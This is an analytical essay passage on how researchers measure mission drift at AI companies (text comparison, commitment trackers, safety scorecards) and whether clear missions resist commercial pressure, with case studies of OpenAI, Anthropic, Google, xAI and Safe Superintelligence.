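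Securities law punishes misleading statements to investors but doesn't require a company to serve the public. A promise to benefit humanity, like the one in Anthropic's prospectus, is unlikely to support a lawsuit. American courts usually dismiss claims based on vague corporate optimism, which they call puffery, because they reason that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A statement that the company tests every model for biological risks before release could support a lawsuit, because a plaintiff could prove it false. Vague wording therefore protects a company under securities law much as it does under the PBC statute.

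Investors who sue also have to show that the misleading statement cost them money, typically because the share price fell when the truth came out. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring a case without proving such a loss. If a company quietly puts profit ahead of its mission and its share price rises, stockholders have no loss to sue over until an accident or scandal brings the price down.

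## How researchers track drift over time

Anyone who accuses a company of drift, in court or elsewhere, has to compare its present with its past. Researchers can measure clarity from a single text, but to measure drift they need at least two observations from different times and some reason to think that the difference between them favors revenue or investors.

### Comparing texts

The simplest approach is to compare two versions of the same document. The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either:

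overlap = shared distinct words / all distinct words

A score of 1 means that the texts use the same words, and 0 means that they have none in common.

For example, the mission description in OpenAI's tax form has 17 distinct words for 2023 and ten for 2024, excluding the opening "OpenAI's mission is".

| Only in 2023 (11 words) | In both (6 words) | Only in 2024 (4 words) |
|---|---|---|
| build, general-purpose, AI, safely, unconstrained, by, a, need, generate, financial, return | to, artificial, intelligence, that, benefits, humanity | ensure, general, all, of |

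The overlap is 6/21, or about 0.29, which suggests a substantial rewrite. But the formula gives "safely" the same weight as "a", so the overlap doesn't measure which deletions mattered. Deleting only "safely" from OpenAI's 2023 wording would have given an overlap of 16/17, or 0.94, the same as deleting only the abbreviation "AI". Changing "unconstrained" to "constrained" would have reversed the company's position on financial return, and the overlap would still have been 0.89.

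Small decisions about counting also affect the result. If a researcher treats "general-purpose" as two words, "general" appears in both texts, which raises the overlap to 0.33. The choice of document matters far more. The 2024 wording matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, so a researcher who compared those two texts would get a score of 1 and report no change.

Text comparison is therefore better at finding changes than at measuring them. Once a program flags a change, researchers can record whether it removed a limit on the company, added one or only tidied the wording, and whether investors stood to gain. The deletions of "safely" and the phrase about financial return would deserve a closer look, but the deletion of "AI" would not.

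The method is most valuable for legal filings, which companies can change without telling anyone. xAI registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, a month later. It dropped that status in May 2024 but was still claiming it in court a year afterward, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Comparing the company's filings would have revealed the change in status, but comparing versions of its public mission, "understand the universe", would not have.

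### Tracking commitments

A commitment tracker follows specific promises instead of whole texts. The researcher copies each promise word for word, saves the page it came from, and records its date and any deadline. Next, the researcher decides what evidence would count as keeping the promise, then marks it as kept, changed, broken or not yet due, and updates the entry as new evidence appears.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. This promise is easy to track because it has a deadline and the frameworks are public. METR, an organization that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, the list included at least 11 developers, one of which, Magic, was not among the original 16. Two of the original 16, Mistral and Z.ai, had still not published a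 framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Counting frameworks doesn't show whether they are any good. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, therefore rated each company's policy in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It concluded that companies had fallen short overall, but credited many of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short on Safety Promises*. Such ratings are more informative than a count, but they depend on the rater's idea of a good policy.

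Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made their judgments easier to check by writing a detailed rubric, which they used to score 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 onward. In the published version, OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, and the average was 54%, compared with 52% in the first preprint. Wang and colleagues probably changed some scores or criteria between versions, so a gap of a point or two between companies means little.

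Averages can also hide the most important failure. If all eight commitments counted equally, a company that ignored its promise to protect its models from theft but fully kept the other seven would score 87.5%, more than OpenAI did. The study also scored publicly disclosed behavior, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence could receive no credit. A single round of scoring cannot show drift, but repeating it with the same rubric could.

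Promises with escape clauses are harder to score. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust some requirements in response to competitors' behavior. If OpenAI did this, it would still have kept the promise as written. A tracker that recorded the promise as "kept" would reward companies for adding escape clauses. It is better to record each new escape clause as a change to the promise, on the date the company adds it.

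### Scorecards

Scorecards cover more than explicit promises. For the July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3. It organized the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains that suited their expertise. They judged against absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

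The table compares the latest governance grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Only one of the four governance indicators concerns a company's legal structure and mandate. The other three concern employees' ability to report wrongdoing safely. For one of these, the institute's staff scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 points.

| Company | Governance grade, December 2025 | Governance grade, July 2026 | Whistleblowing policy, July 2026 (out of 10) |
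|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 4.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | D | F | 1.0 |
| Z.ai | D | F | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.5 |

The changes in grade don't show that Anthropic's structure improved while OpenAI's deteriorated. The reviewers received the same description of OpenAI's structure as in the previous edition. The description of Anthropic's structure was a year old and still treated the trust's majority on the board as a future event, although the company had announced that majority seven weeks before the evidence closed. The changes must have had another cause, such as the evidence on whistleblowing, the reviewers' choice of weights or the arrival of a new reviewer. Reviewers did criticize OpenAI over the alleged firing of an employee,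 Ryan Beiermeister.

Letter grades can also exaggerate small movements. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28. Anthropic's score has hardly moved, from 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) to 2.67 and then 2.66. Yet the reviewers found that over this period Anthropic, like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened its pledges to pause development. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, although one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The framework's added detail apparently raised the grade more than the weaker pledge lowered it. A company's overall score on a scorecard like this one can therefore hold steady while the company abandons an important commitment.

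The graders also apply their own standard rather than the company's mission, so a company can earn an F without having drifted if it never promised what they want. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, complained that the index penalizes this approach, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral argues that its customers can add the safeguards they need and that open models prevent a few companies from deciding what is safe for everyone.

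The *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026 avoids this problem by judging OpenAI against the memorandum it signed with California. Its makers are critics of OpenAI who wrote to the state's attorney general in May 2026, arguing that the company's boards lacked safeguards for independent oversight. A year after the signing, they went through the memorandum's obligations by subject and gave a verdict on each, citing news reports and court documents.

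The critics concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The distinction is useful because a company can do exactly what an agreement requires while defeating its purpose. However, the critics' account of the intent is partly their own interpretation, whereas the agreement's wording is public. They also point to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, made about two months after the memorandum, when Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally owned Cerebras shares. This is evidence of a conflict of interest, but weaker evidence of commercial drift, which concerns gains to the company or its investors rather than directors' private holdings.

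The *OpenAI Report Card* was harsher on safety, saying that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission and dismantled its safety teams since then. The first charge is based on the change in the tax form, which did not alter the mission in the nonprofit's certificate. For the second, the summary dates the closure of four teams to after the restructuring, but the fuller account spreads the closures over roughly two years. OpenAI disbanded one of the four, the Superalignment team, in May 2024, 17 months before it signed the memorandum. The closures may still be part of a longer drift, but not all of them can be evidence of how OpenAI behaved under the agreement.

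### Measuring conduct

Some researchers measure what companies do rather than what they promise. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes problems in products already on the market, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses.

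Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with such problems. The companies increasingly focused their research on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to bias in deployed systems. Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives help explain the gap, because a company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may lose customers or attract regulators.

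A comparison with the universities weakens this explanation. They have no chatbot sales to protect, yet only 6% of their papers dealt with the same problems. By the study's raw counts, safety and reliability also made up a larger share of the companies' papers than of the universities', about 15% compared with 12%. But academics might study deployed systems more if companies gave them the data, and the study describes how little access they have. If so, the 6% doesn't show what researchers would choose to study without commercial pressure, and the comparison can't settle the matter.

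Publications are also an imperfect record of research. A company might study how its chatbot affects vulnerable users, fix what it finds and publish nothing. The researchers excluded system cards, the documents in which companies report tests of a new model, so their count would miss some relevant work. A fall in publications could mean that a company has stopped doing the research or stopped sharing it. Both could be commercial drift, but only stopping the research would leave users less protected.

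The staff and computing power a company gives to safety work would be more direct evidence, since both are expensive and can't be used for products at the same time. But outsiders rarely have reliable figures. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there, only about 16 remained. This was one critic's estimate, and it depended on whom he counted as working on safety. It is easier to confirm that a team has closed, but its members may leave, move to product work or continue the same research in another department.

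Computing power is even harder to observe. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Outsiders could not check whether it kept this promise because the company didn't publish records of how it divided up its processors.

### When growth looks like drift

Even accurate figures can mislead, as researchers found with the growing loan sizes that critics cited against microfinance lenders. The average loan was easy to calculate because lenders publish their total lending and number of borrowers, but they don't publish how poor those borrowers are.

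Economists who study microfinance pointed out that average loans can rise for reasons other than drift. Many lenders start a new customer with a small loan and offer a larger one after the customer repays it. Suppose a lender begins with 1,000 poor borrowers who take $100 each. Three years later, the same people are borrowing $300 each for growing businesses, and the lender has added another 1,000 poor borrowers at $100. The average loan has doubled to $200, even though the lender has twice as many poor customers as before and hasn't lent to anyone wealthy.

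The average loan size would also rise if a lender made some large loans to shopkeepers and used the profits to serve more poor households, even though this would help its mission. And drift can occur without changing the average, as it would if the lender replaced its poorest borrowers with slightly richer people who also wanted $100.

A better measure would compare only first loans, which would remove the effect of customers borrowing more over time. Asking new borrowers about their income would be better still, because the mission concerns their poverty, not the size of their loans.

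Two measures of drift in an AI company can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a company grows from 500 employees to 5,000, and its safety researchers increase from 50 to 150. Their number has tripled, but their share of staff has fallen from 10% to 3%. The number matters more if safety work consists mostly of testing a few major models, but the falling share is a warning if every new product and customer creates new risks. Researchers should report both figures and explain which one fits the company's mission, instead of choosing whichever supports their case.

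### Comparing companies with different structures

Lévesque asked whether a company's legal structure affects what it does. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic suit this question because they have similar missions but different structures. OpenAI has also changed its structure twice, which allows a comparison over time. If structure restrained companies, those with more protective structures should more often choose the mission when it conflicts with profit. Lévesque concluded that all three end up favoring financial interest, which is evidence against that.

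This design comes closer than the others to testing what causes drift, because a scorecard can show that Anthropic has better practices than Google DeepMind without showing why. The governance grades in the Future of Life Institute's index are especially unsuitable for testing causes. Companies earn them partly by having a protective structure, so using the grades as evidence that the structure works would be circular.

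But three companies are a small sample, and they differ in much more than legal form. Google is older than the others and has a huge advertising business, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside investors. Any of these differences could hide an effect of structure or create the appearance of one. OpenAI also became a PBC only in October 2025, and Anthropic's trust gained its majority in April 2026, so similar conduct before those dates can't show that the finished structures make no difference.

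The conclusion is also so sweeping that a single clear case of one of these companies giving up significant money for its mission, with no commercial reason to do so, would contradict it. Critics and defenders will disagree about whether a costly decision was also good for business, so researchers making this kind of comparison need to set a rule for classifying such decisions before they look at them.

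### Starting dates and disclosure

Each of these methods depends on the baseline the researcher chooses. OpenAI's final restructuring was better for its mission than the company's December 2024 proposal, but worse than the operating agreement of its earlier for-profit arm. Both comparisons are accurate, so a critic or defender can choose whichever supports their case.

Disclosure creates a different bias. The Future of Life Institute's index reports that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models. OpenAI admitted that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the index recommended that it assess the risks of that use earlier. The advice was sensible, but companies that kept quiet about the same practice avoided the criticism. Tracking broken promises creates a similar problem, because a company that never promised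 to pause can't be counted as breaking that promise.

Scoring undisclosed information as zero overcorrects. In the institute's analysis of whistleblowing policies, Google DeepMind, which has no public policy, scored 5.6 largely because it answered the institute's survey. Z.ai skipped the survey's whistleblowing questions and scored zero. Z.ai's protections may be poor, but a zero doesn't distinguish a bad policy from an unknown one.

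### Interested graders and missing comparisons

Many of the people who grade AI companies want to change them. The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to put reputational pressure on companies. It chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but Axios points out that several are prominent advocates who share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Companies also have a stake in the results, and the institute had to assume their official statements were true.

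Graders who are not impartial may still be right. Safety experts tend to worry about AI, but a panel without them would know less. The remedy is to let others check the grades. The institute helps by publishing its evidence, but it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers agreed.

The hardest thing to supply is a comparison company that resembles the others but doesn't face the same pressure. Without one, researchers can't separate the effect of a company's own decisions from changes that affect the whole industry. The institute's overall scores illustrate the problem. OpenAI's rose from 2.10 to 2.31 between the editions before and after its restructuring. Over the same period Google DeepMind, which did not restructure, rose from 1.76 to 2.08, and Anthropic rose by only 0.03. The usual way to adjust for a shared trend is:

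estimated effect = change at the company − change at the comparison company

With Google DeepMind as the comparison, the estimate is 0.21 − 0.32, or −0.11, so restructuring seems to have done harm. With Anthropic, it is 0.21 − 0.03, or +0.18, so restructuring seems to have helped. Neither result deserves much confidence, especially because the institute added indicators between the two editions.

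### A better design

A stronger study would combine these methods and fix its rules in advance:

1. **Record promises as companies make them.** Researchers would save missions, legal filings and policies at regular intervals. They would list each commitment on the day it appeared, along with the evidence that would show whether the company had kept it.
2. **Use several starting dates.** They would measure each commitment from its own date and report changes in the mission from the founding, from each restructuring and from the previous year.
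3. **Give a range when evidence is missing.** If a company had kept five of ten commitments, broken two and disclosed nothing about three, its score would be between 50% and 80%. More disclosure would narrow the range without automatically lowering the score.
4. **Choose coders who disagree.** At least one critic and one person acceptable to the companies would score each change independently, with company names removed where possible. The researchers would publish both sets of scores and their kappa.
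5. **Have an auditor check conduct.** The auditor would see confidential figures on safety staff and computing power and publish both totals and shares. Illinois's SB 315, a state law that requires independent audits of AI developers, could provide a route to such access.
6. **Apply the same rules to every company.** Researchers would report results against each possible comparison company, including ordinary corporations such as Alphabet and Meta.

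The coders would also record who gained from each change and what keeping the promise would have cost the company, so that the study wouldn't count every broken promise as commercial drift.

Coders would still recognize many of the texts with the names removed, and five or ten companies are too few for firm statistical conclusions. Researchers could use archived pages and state filings to apply the document checks back to 2015, but they could check past staffing and computing power only if the companies had kept their old records and agreed to share them.

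## Does a clear mission help a company resist commercial pressure?

Even a complete record of what AI companies promised and did would not show whether clearer wording would have changed their conduct. The studies that link clarity with performance don't show it either, because none of them observed a company choosing between its mission and a profit. What remains is an argument and a handful of cases to test it on. The argument has four premises:

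1. Clear wording lets people see when a company departs from its mission.
2. A visible departure costs the company something it values, such as staff, customers or capital.
3. The company cannot cheaply rewrite the text instead.
4. The text forbids something profitable, so the mission and the money really do conflict.

A company that would profit from a departure can make it quietly or change the text in public:

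gain from a quiet departure = profit − (chance of exposure × cost of exposure)

gain from an open rewrite = profit − cost of rewriting

Clear wording may not be enough to resist commercial pressure when the company can edit its mission. To take invented figures, suppose a company would earn $2 billion by departing from its mission but lose $6 billion if critics proved a breach. If the mission is so vague that critics have only a 10% chance of proving one, the expected cost is $0.6 billion and the company comes out $1.4 billion ahead. Clear wording might raise the chance to 80% and the expected cost to $4.8 billion, which is more than the company would earn. But if the company can delete the promise at a cost of $1 billion in bad publicity, it will still gain $1 billion.

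### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the effort computing power amounting to "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Unlike OpenAI's mission, this promise had a number and a deadline. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got anything close to that amount, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. Executives repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

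Whether OpenAI had broken its promise depends on when the computing power was due. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and mentioned several possible readings. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it would have owed the team these amounts:

| Reading of the promise | Total over four years | Due after ten months |
|---|---|---|
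| 20 units every year | 80 | 16.7 |
| 5 units every year | 20 | 4.2 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 20 | 0.8 |

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months, which also removed the people with the most reason to track whether it kept its promise. If the team had received two units by then, OpenAI would have been far behind a schedule of 20 or even 5 units a year, but ahead of one that left most of the total until the fourth year. The promise looked exact because it included a number, but it had no schedule, so nobody could have proved before 2027 that OpenAI had fallen short on every reading.

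Those people also had reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman said OpenAI had never used this power and was correcting the paperwork. Still, a clearly worded mission exposes a departure from it only if someone who can see the company's records is free to talk about them.

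The number helped in one way, by giving reporters and former staff a specific claim to check. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. It is less certain that commercial pressure caused the shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem grew worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever, the team's most influential advocate, stopped coming to work. Teams often lose budget when they lose such an advocate, whatever the company's finances. Another source said the problem had existed from the start.

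OpenAI's closure of its Mission Alignment team caused less controversy over what the company owed than its closure of Superalignment. OpenAI had created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote its mission. In early 2026 it moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. With Superalignment, critics could at least point to OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute. But the Mission Alignment team's purpose was as broad as the mission itself, so critics could regret its closure without being able to name an obligation that OpenAI had failed to meet.

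### What broken promises cost

The main harm to OpenAI from ending Superalignment was the loss of researchers. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he soon joined Anthropic. By August 2024, eight more researchers had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders (Fortune, 2024). They didn't all leave over the broken promise, and some might have left anyway. Investors were less troubled, valuing OpenAI at $80 billion in February 2024 and $157 billion in October. If a company can break a promise and lose researchers but not capital, the promise gives little protection against pressure that comes from the need for capital.

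Anthropic's case is a cleaner test because the company itself announced the change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, covers catastrophic risks from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place, but it dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026.

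In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Governments had done less than it had hoped, and some of the safeguards it expected to need were more than any single company could put in place alone. It cited the research organization RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

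The company's other reason was competition. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its rivals at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Anthropic judges for itself whether either situation has arisen. Neither covers a close race against a less careful rival, when a delay would lose the most business. In its policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases,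 but it doesn't promise to.

The old promise was also less firm than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an escape clause to the policy's first version. In 2023 it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading toward imminent catastrophe. From 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Yet some employees had presented the policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Another critic, Oliver Habryka, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment the company could not back out of.

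Anthropic lost trust over a promise that its own text had already weakened. thezvi thought that people had relied on the old promises and should now give less weight to the new ones, but he credited Anthropic for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking its word. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive, concluding that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also saw value in the new risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

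Removing the promise had no obvious financial cost for Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave its safety framework a higher grade after the change, and nine months later investors bought shares at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion. Nobody can know what the valuation would have been if Anthropic had kept the promise, but the loss of trust did not stop the company from raising very large sums.

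Google's experience suggests that the consequences of departing from a company's mission depend on who objects and how much power they have. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people.

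In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. The pledge had been specific enough for reporters to notice its removal the same day. About 300 of DeepMind's London staff reportedly sought to join a union afterward, partly because of the change, but employees did not revolt on the scale of 2018. A year earlier, Google had fired about 50 people over protests against a contract with the Israeli government, so employees had reason to think objecting was riskier than before.

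Alphabet's shares fell about 7% the day after the deletion, but the company had also just reported disappointing cloud sales and much higher spending plans, so the fall is poor evidence that investors were penalizing the deletion. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

### Who can rewrite the text

Google's executives could delete the weapons pledge because it was only a company policy. xAI gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation with little trouble, though a legal status should be harder to abandon than a policy. That status was unambiguous, even though xAI's mission to "understand the universe" is vague.

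xAI ended its status in May 2024. It announced $6 billion in new funding the same month, and Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. xAI gave no public reason at the time, so any connection with the funding is a guess. The change was cheap in any case. No attorney general or independent trust had to approve it, Musk controlled the company, and the press did not report it until August 2025. The public mission stayed the same throughout, so anyone watching only that text would have missed the change.

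Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is easier to track because the company publishes each version with a list of changes. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions in less than three years. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust cannot veto a change, though it can replace the directors it elected.

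In May 2025 Anthropic revised its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next level of security had to withstand, and it brought that level into force the same month. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of outsiders was the greater danger. This may be right, but a standard puts less pressure on a company that can change it just before having to meet it. Other revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, one gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

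Most of the texts that are hardest to change are vague. OpenAI Group cannot alter its mission without the Foundation's approval, but the mission itself rules out almost nothing. The exact promises about computing power, pauses and weapons were in announcements and policies that executives or directors could revise. OpenAI's rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety questions comes closest to being both precise and legally protected, but it limits their reasons without specifying what they must decide.

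None of the broken promises therefore tests the strongest version of the argument for clarity. An exact release rule in a certificate of incorporation, with an outside body able to veto amendments, would be a much better test than anything OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI has tried.

### When profit counts as part of the mission

Even an exact and protected mission would not help a company resist commercial pressure if it never required the company to give up money. Safe Superintelligence comes closest to having a mission that requires this. At its launch, the company described its work as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", and because it promises only one product, it cannot pay its bills by selling a chatbot in the meantime.

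Safe Superintelligence's early record fits its mission. Investors had put in about $3 billion by April 2025, when they valued the company at $32 billion, but it had released no product by the end of that year. Meta reportedly tried to buy it, and Sutskever wrote that the company was flattered by such interest but wanted to see its work through. Meta then hired his co-founder Daniel Gross, who had been Safe Superintelligence's chief executive.

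But the company has had less to resist than its rivals. It has no customers to lose, no quarterly sales to report and no computing contracts on the scale of OpenAI's. Its investors knew when they bought their shares that they would wait for a return. The mission will face a harder test if the money runs low while a profitable product is within reach. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said the plan might change because superintelligence could take longer than expected, and because there was value in having powerful AI out in the world where it could affect people. The mission's clarity would make an early release for either reason a visible departure from the launch statement, as the argument predicts, but it might not prevent the release.

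A company can justify selling a product as part of its mission by arguing that people benefit from seeing powerful AI in use. Anthropic makes a more developed argument that a careful company must stay among the leading developers to do useful safety research and influence the rest. If that were true without limit, profit and mission would never conflict, because holding back a model would reduce the company's revenue and therefore its influence, making the world less safe.

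The argument that commercial success brings influence has some merit. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first safety policy, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required such frameworks. A company with no advanced models would probably have had less effect. But Anthropic had this influence in 2023, when it was a small fraction of its present size. Its best example therefore shows that a company needs some commercial success to be influential, but not that more is always better.

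To make the claim testable, a company would have to state how much success is enough, for example that it needs to stay within six months of the leading model. If it were three months ahead, it could then delay a release by up to nine months and still meet that target. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a significant lead follows the same principle, although it gives no number for "significant". Without such a limit, executives can defend any profitable decision as good for safety, and even a precisely worded mission stops constraining them.

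### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic did turn down a powerful customer in 2026. In January the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded that AI contractors make their models available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Amodei on February 24, the same day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

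On March 3 Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). He did so through two designations, each under a separate law. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

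Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who study companies controlled by nonprofits and foundations, attribute the refusal to Anthropic's structure. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they argue that Anthropic's trust exists to govern the company and takes no profit, so the company has to judge a defense contract by whether it serves safe AI. OpenAI's board has another argument available, because it can present the same contract as income for its Foundation's charitable work. But the timing weakens this explanation of the refusal, because Anthropic did not announce that the trust's appointees had a majority on its board until April 14, six weeks after the government's decision. The trustees may have supported the refusal but probably couldn't have forced it.

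The mission's wording explains even less. Someone at Anthropic could argue that a safe transition to transformative AI requires keeping the technology away from autonomous weapons. A colleague could reply that it requires a strong American military, and Anthropic was already selling to the Pentagon. The mission also concerns the whole world, so nobody could have worked out from it alone that the limit on surveillance would protect only Americans.

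The two limits mattered more. Because they were specific, Anthropic couldn't accept "all lawful purposes" and claim that nothing had changed. A promise to support only responsible military uses would have allowed a compromise that each side could describe in its own way. The limits also let outsiders see what Anthropic was refusing. That fits the claim that clear wording makes departures visible.

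But Anthropic had written the limits itself and could have dropped them, as it dropped the pause promise that same week. They stayed in place because Amodei and the other leaders who backed him decided to keep them. The founders' 50.1% of ordinary votes, described in the prospectus that autumn, would protect a similar decision today. Founder control allows a refusal but doesn't make one likely, since the founders could also use it to accept. The best explanation is that the founders were willing to refuse and that the specific limits made it hard to give way quietly.

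The limits also made Anthropic easier to punish, since a company with vaguer limits might have given the government less to cite. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court's majority concluded that the government excluded Anthropic for refusing a specific contract term, not for its public advocacy. Steptoe reports that the court also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms of use.

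The episode may be weak evidence about commercial pressure. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, less than 5% of its 2025 revenue even if the department had paid all of it in one year. The bigger threat was political. The supply chain label let the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products, and the department asked some of them to certify that they weren't using any. Investors seeking a higher return would have used different means and wanted different concessions.

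Both kinds of pressure pushed the same way, because giving in would have protected revenue. Anthropic accepted the risk of losing sales well beyond the contract, which is evidence against Lévesque's conclusion that the leading companies always end up favoring financial interest. The counterexample is imperfect, because a refusal can also attract customers and recruits who admire it. Anthropic's employees may well have preferred to refuse, and employees were the superstakeholders who defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, so investors had little reason to revolt, whatever the dispute cost.

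### The case for broad missions

Defenders of broad missions can accept most of this evidence and draw the opposite conclusion, that exact promises are the problem.

One problem with specific commitments is that they go out of date. If OpenAI had kept its 20% promise by giving its safety team five units of computing power a year for four years, while its total doubled every year from 100 units, the team's share would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. Anthropic used three different wordings of its threshold for automated AI research between February and July 2026, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

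Exact promises also encourage people to follow the letter and forget the purpose. Williams and Freund report an argument from Anthropic that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. Suppose a company must pause if a model passes 80% on a test of weapons knowledge. Staff whose bonuses depend on the launch have an incentive to favor a version of the test on which the model scores 79%. If there were no such rule, they could report the result honestly without triggering a pause. Anthropic considered defining its later safeguards so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

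When a company publicly drops an exact promise, it can encourage others to weaken theirs, a risk it would have avoided by never making the promise. Eleven other developers had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by the time Anthropic removed its pause promise. Williams and Freund worry that some of them will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

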